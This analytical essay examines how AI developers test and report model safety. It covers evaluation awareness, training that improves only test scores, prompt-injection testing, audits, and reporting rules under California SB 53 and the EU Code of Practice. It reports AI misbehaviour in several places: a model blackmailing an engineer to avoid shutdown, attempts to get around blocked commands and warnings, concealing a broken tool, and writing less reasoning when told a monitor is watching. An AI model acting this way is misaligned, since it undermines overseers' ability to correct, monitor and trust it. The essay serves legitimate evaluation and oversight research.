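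OpenAI then kept only the tasks on which neither model had shown such signs. On these tasks, Astra received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on the full set. Astra's advantage should have shrunk if it had behaved better mainly in the runs where it wrote about being tested. The small increase is probably due to chance, since the full comparison includes only 107 flags. GPT-6 Sol showed signs of awareness about half as often as Astra, and its reduction in serious flags was 36 percent on all tasks and 37 percent after similar filtering.

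This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it can't remove runs in which Astra recognised the test without saying so. There are also reasons to treat silence as weaker evidence that Astra didn't notice a test than it was for earlier models. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told models to reason in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1 percent. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately less. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, but noticing a test may not require complex reasoning.

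Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own audits. For the main case studies in one report, it chose transcripts in which the model never said it was being evaluated, but it wrote that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI also showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated continuations of a task and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the simulation were perfectly realistic. OpenAI considers this test more informative about evaluation awareness than the rates of written remarks. But Sol is the older model, and Astra may detect differences that Sol misses.

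The figures in this section for Astra's awareness of being tested range from 9.6 to 50.6 percent, depending on the tasks and the reasoning effort, so no single percentage describes it. Ulurmak and Kurban are therefore right to insist that claims about evaluation awareness state their conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

### Training that improves only the test

Anthropic has produced some of the clearest evidence that training can give a model a good score on a test while barely changing its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 the company found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train such behaviour out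 of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three of these tests.

They first tried training on dilemmas very close to those in the test. They had Claude generate thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Surprisingly, this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of such data lowered it to about 1 percent.

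A system card could have presented that as a score of 99 percent. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues had held out. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. In terms of the Bayesian example, the developer has made a clean result almost certain whether or not the model behaves well elsewhere, so the test no longer distinguishes models that do from models that don't.

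Kutasov and colleagues then tried training data that looked nothing like the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing to gain, gives thoughtful advice. This training produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest earlier set of dilemmas. It also gave the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. The two trained models would have had almost the same score in a system card, and only the audit showed that one had improved more broadly.

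Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on the synthetic dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the dilemmas without having trained on them. They caution that Opus 4.5's zero describes its performance on the current tests and doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

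In a variant of one dilemma, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a different name makes the model drift from the character shaped by safety training and fall back on what it learned from fiction about AI. A test that always uses the name Claude would understate how often the model misbehaves in products where customers rename it.

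These experiments used old models, all from one company. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. But they needed only a counterexample, a model that does very well on a test without improving as much elsewhere, and they found one in both an experiment and a product.

Another Anthropic experiment shows how identical training examples can lead to different dispositions. Two models were first given training based on different written specifications of their values. Both then learned from the same examples of preferences about cheese. On other subjects, such as art and transportation, each model's preferences followed its own specification. The models would presumably have scored much alike on a test about cheese, and that test couldn't have revealed the differences that their earlier training produced on other subjects.

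Prompt-injection tests for OpenAI's dots agents may be a current example of a test that closely resembles training, because the attacks came from an internal version of GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training. OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails, mixed with harmless ones, and none succeeded. In a second test, the attacker used feedback to refine a single email, and all 2,638 attempts failed. Human testers did find weaknesses that the automated attacker had missed. OpenAI changed its rules on user confirmation in response, and it launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities, which it says are difficult to exploit.

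### Reasons to think that Astra's improvement carries over

Test results are still some evidence about a model's dispositions. OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and warnings after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned their answers. Its training may have included similar situations, but Astra would still have had to generalise from them at least somewhat.

Astra's large improvements on tests that are far from saturated also count in its favour. Attempts to get around warnings fell from 64 to 19 percent. On the message-board test, the model engaged with the board in 27 percent of samples, down from 84 percent. In a later version of the test with a broken search tool, Sol failed to admit the problem 77.8 percent of the time and Astra 1.6 percent. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, GPT-5, on tasks with disabled tools, so practice may explain part of this result.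 Chance can't explain differences of this size on tests of any reasonable length, and a fix for one narrow case would be unlikely to improve all of these behaviours.

The failures in the remaining 19 percent are embarrassing, but they make the other results somewhat more believable. A model that always behaved well when it suspected a test, and only then, would have little reason to fail this one so often. It might still ignore a warning because the stakes were low, as OpenAI says they mostly were. Even so, these failures are evidence that Astra doesn't conceal all its bad behaviour from testers.

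The message-board result is also stronger than a plain zero, because OpenAI reports what Astra did before it could have failed. Astra found the board in nearly every run and engaged with it in 27 percent, but never followed its improper instructions, so it can't have passed by overlooking the board. Astra's improvement on the test with warnings also held when OpenAI repeated that test with simulated deadlines of between four minutes and a year. Astra persisted in 15.0 to 17.2 percent of runs, close to its 17.4 percent at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions that the lowest rate, at the one-year deadline, may reflect less engagement with the task.

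Training can produce tendencies that carry over to other situations, as Anthropic's advice experiment showed. In its other experiment, Anthropic trained first on specifications, then found that fine-tuning on simple one-message conversations could improve behaviour in complex tasks with tools. A developer whose model passed unrelated tests after this kind of training would have better reason to trust it than one who had trained on the tests themselves.

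An audit is also more trustworthy if it can catch models that were deliberately made bad. In one trial, Anthropic had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models, three of which were overt saboteurs. They identified all three and didn't flag either of the two benign models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 tries. Five models is a small sample, but the trial shows that an audit would probably catch a model that openly tried to sabotage its developer. Anthropic claims only that its audit would detect overt sabotage by current Claude models, and a model that misbehaves only when it detects no oversight would be much harder to catch.

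## What would a developer have to publish for these numbers to be checked?

OpenAI could have given the number of runs behind GPT-6 Astra's zero on the planted hacking target in a few characters. A developer would need to publish eight things with a safety score for outsiders to check it properly, and most of them are nearly as short.

| What to publish | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Number of failures and number of trials | A perfect score that comes from a few dozen prompts or from rounding |
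| What counts as one trial, and how many separate scenarios the trials came from | Repeats of a few scenarios that look like independent evidence |
| How the developer chose the prompts, and whether earlier models' failures shaped them | A head start for the new model |
| Configuration: model version, system prompt, filters, reasoning effort | A score for a different product from the one customers get, or the best of several settings |
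| Grader accuracy on answers that people also marked | Failures that the grader missed, or good answers that it failed |
| The confidence interval and the method behind it | A zero margin at 100 percent, or a lead that chance could explain |
| Whether the developer trained on the test items or similar ones | A score that reflects practice on the test |
| Every test the developer ran on the subject, including those it left out | Selection of the flattering results |

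Readers can sometimes work out a missing count from rounding or error margins, but they cannot detect a test that the developer ran and left out. If a developer compares two equally safe models on ten tests and publishes only the results where the new model scored higher, it will publish about five. All five would be accurate and show an improvement, and each could include a proper sample size and error margin. To prevent this, the developer could publish its list of tests before running them and then account for each one, much as social scientists do when they preregister a study.

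### One row, rewritten

An invented row in a card's main table reads "Self-harm conversations: 100%". With all eight items, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Grader flagged 0 of 400 conversations |
| One trial | One conversation, which fails if any reply is harmful; 40 scenarios, 10 conversations each |
| Prompts | Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios; the other 15 come from conversations that the previous model failed |
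| Configuration | Released version with the consumer system prompt, default effort and no outer filters; one run |
| Grader accuracy | People re-read a random 150 conversations and found 2 failures that the grader had missed |
| Corrected failure rate | 1.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4 to 4.7% |
| Training | No scenario appeared in training, but similar ones did |
| Other tests | Two more self-harm tests, both in the appendix |

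The original 100 percent was an accurate count of the grader's marks, but the model did fail. The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats the 150 conversations as independent when they come from only 40 scenarios. If people had re-read all 400 conversations and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.7 percent if the conversations were independent and 7.2 percent if the ten in each scenario always turned out alike. A reader can calculate that range only because the entry gives the number of scenarios.

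The entry also warns against comparing the new model with the previous one on this test, since 15 of the 40 scenarios are there because the previous model failed them. A fairer comparison would use only the other 25.

### What developers publish now

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers much of this list. It was developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria include the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty, the model version and whether anyone compared the autograder with human markers. None covers omitted tests or training on similar questions.

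Under STREAM, a report gets credit only for information it contains. If the same rule applied to tests of harmful requests, Anthropic's September card would get no credit for method details that appear only in earlier cards.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full. None met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

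No report did well throughout. Even counting criteria met only partly, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any single test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test, which the other two companies didn't, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard, though they sent their findings to the companies for comment.

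On that virology test, OpenAI had models pick a single right answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends having models identify every right answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI disclosed the format it used but not that this easier version might hide an improvement, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this potentially dangerous kind of troubleshooting.

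For a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a system that collects published test results and flags missing details. (Reuel is one of the Stanford researchers who criticised the Astra card in Fortune.) The survey covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to re-run the test, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

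Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. In the collection, 180 pairs of model and benchmark had results from both the developer and someone else. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them on average. Only 1.8 percent of all model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases.

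These figures may overstate how much developers withhold. Some of the results come from leaderboards and automatic conversions, which can lose details that the original report contained. The 5 percent threshold ignores sampling variance, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. Reuel and colleagues also measured whether details were present, not how good the tests were. They found outside reporting more common for safety benchmarks than for tests of agents, but this helps little with the refusal tests in system cards because many of those are private.

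*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes public reporting on outside tests as "sparse and inconsistent". System cards often omit the testers' methods and sometimes their names. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside testing without saying who did it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues base this assessment on published literature and their own experience, not on a count. They cite analyses suggesting that reporting has become worse over time, whereas Reed and colleagues have the impression that it has become more detailed. Neither claim is based on a measurement of the 2026 cards.

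Some developers report no results at all in major areas. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the safety reports of eight developers. Five mentioned tests related to biological or chemical weapons, though Meta did not describe its methods. Five covered hacking, four covered deception or other misaligned behaviour, and three covered the ability to automate AI research. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported no tests in any of these areas, but they may have run some privately. The comparison records which subjects and kinds of method a developer described, so a developer could do well in it without publishing any sample sizes.

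### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

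The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. The duty to publish therefore does not cover many of the near-perfect scores in system cards, including those for self-harm conversations and hate speech.

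The act's publication rules don't mention sample sizes or uncertainty. They encourage developers to follow industry best practice but don't require it. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why and keep the original for five years. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban is unlikely to apply to a perfect score published without a sample size, because such a score is usually accurate but incomplete. Legislators cut the act's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Large developers also send a state office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but the public can't request these summaries.

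In the EU, developers disclose more, but mainly to the regulator. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time of release. The report must contain all test results relevant to large-scale risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. The developer may redact only what national security law requires.

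The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to confirm a near-perfect score. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, five random samples have about a 5 percent chance of including a failure. With 300 samples, the chance rises to 95 percent.

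The Code's requirement to report test results doesn't explicitly mention the number of trials or a confidence interval. But developers must also make their tests reproducible, which is hard to do without recording the number of trials. A developer that skips some of the work because its new model is as safe as an earlier one must leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. The AI Office therefore has good grounds to ask for both figures. The public has less to rely on, because signatories commit to publishing only summarised versions of their reports, and only "as necessary".

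Another chapter of the Code covers technical documentation, including details of a model's data and energy use. Developers keep this documentation for at least ten years and show it to the AI Office and downstream users on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Objections to fuller reporting

A developer could publish all eight items without releasing its test prompts. Releasing the prompts could help people misuse a model, and it could spoil the test, because public prompts tend to end up in training data. Failure counts, confidence intervals and grader error rates don't reveal the wording of any prompt. To explain how it chose the prompts, a developer can publish the selection rule, as OpenAI did for its WildChat test.

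STREAM asks for one example question per test. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps and still show how hard the question is. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. If even a description is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then publicly confirms what it saw.

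Some details could still help attackers. For example, a table of failure rates by subject would show them where a model is weakest. But keeping the table secret offers limited protection, because anyone with access to the model could find those weak subjects by trying a few hundred requests.

Detail also takes time, and developers often test under pressure to launch. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. The invented entry above has about 110 words, and a developer that has calculated a pass rate already knows the number of trials. Human marking takes the most time. If each answer takes two minutes, 300 answers take ten hours, and doing this for 16 policy areas would take one person four working weeks. A developer could reasonably begin with its headline figures. Reuel and colleagues' system extracts what it can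 from existing records because, as they point out, developers have tended not to adopt documentation that they must fill in by hand.

Replacing "100%" with "0 failures in 400" adds only a few words to a system card, and the rest can go in an appendix. Brevity matters because system cards are already so long that few people read them through, and more detail could make this worse. Reuel and colleagues give readers a plain-language summary by default and the technical settings on request. For a test with missing settings, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The people they interviewed generally liked the system, but there is not yet a systematic study of how well it works for readers.

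The hardest objection to answer is that candid developers open themselves to criticism that others avoid by publishing less. Simula could criticise Anthropic's regressions because Anthropic had published the scores, but reviewers can't find regressions when a developer publishes nothing. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety work generally, where careful developers bear the costs and less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less.

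Users don't seem to reward documentation either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download. About three-quarters had safety-specific fields, but these often contained general disclaimers instead of test methods or observed failures. The number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in safety documentation. The study counted keywords, which is a crude measure, and companies that buy access to a closed model may demand more documentation.

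Readers could change these incentives by assuming that a missing count means a small test. A developer with a large test would then gain by publishing its count. Once the counts for the largest tests were public, developers with medium-sized tests would want to distinguish theirs from tiny ones, and so on down. This works only if enough readers notice the missing count. A legal requirement would be more reliable, because it would apply to the developers with the most to hide.

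### What only an outside tester can check

A system card is the developer's own account, so even if it included all eight items, readers would have to trust that the developer counted correctly, tested the version it released and listed every test. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which an independent auditor checks against private records. An auditor with access to a developer's logs and training data could recount the failures, regrade a sample of answers and look for test items in the training data.

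Outside testers can also write tests that the developer didn't think of or chose not to run. The UK institute's simulation revealed attacks by Astra that OpenAI's test with the planted target had not.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did an early audit at this level when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

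Most outside testers today have the same access as ordinary customers. The few who get access before launch rarely have more than a few weeks. Apollo had three days for its tests of Astra, whereas under the EU Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. Developers sometimes update a model during testing, which can invalidate earlier results, and they often decline to promise that they won't train on the tester's prompts. Testers also have a reason to avoid offending developers, because they depend on them for access and sometimes for money.

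Financial auditors can have serious conflicts of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting ($27 million) as for auditing ($25 million). Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. But an audit can be useful without catching fraud. OpenAI's misconfigured health benchmark and mislabelled deception chart both look like honest mistakes, and an outsider with access to the test records could have caught them before publication.
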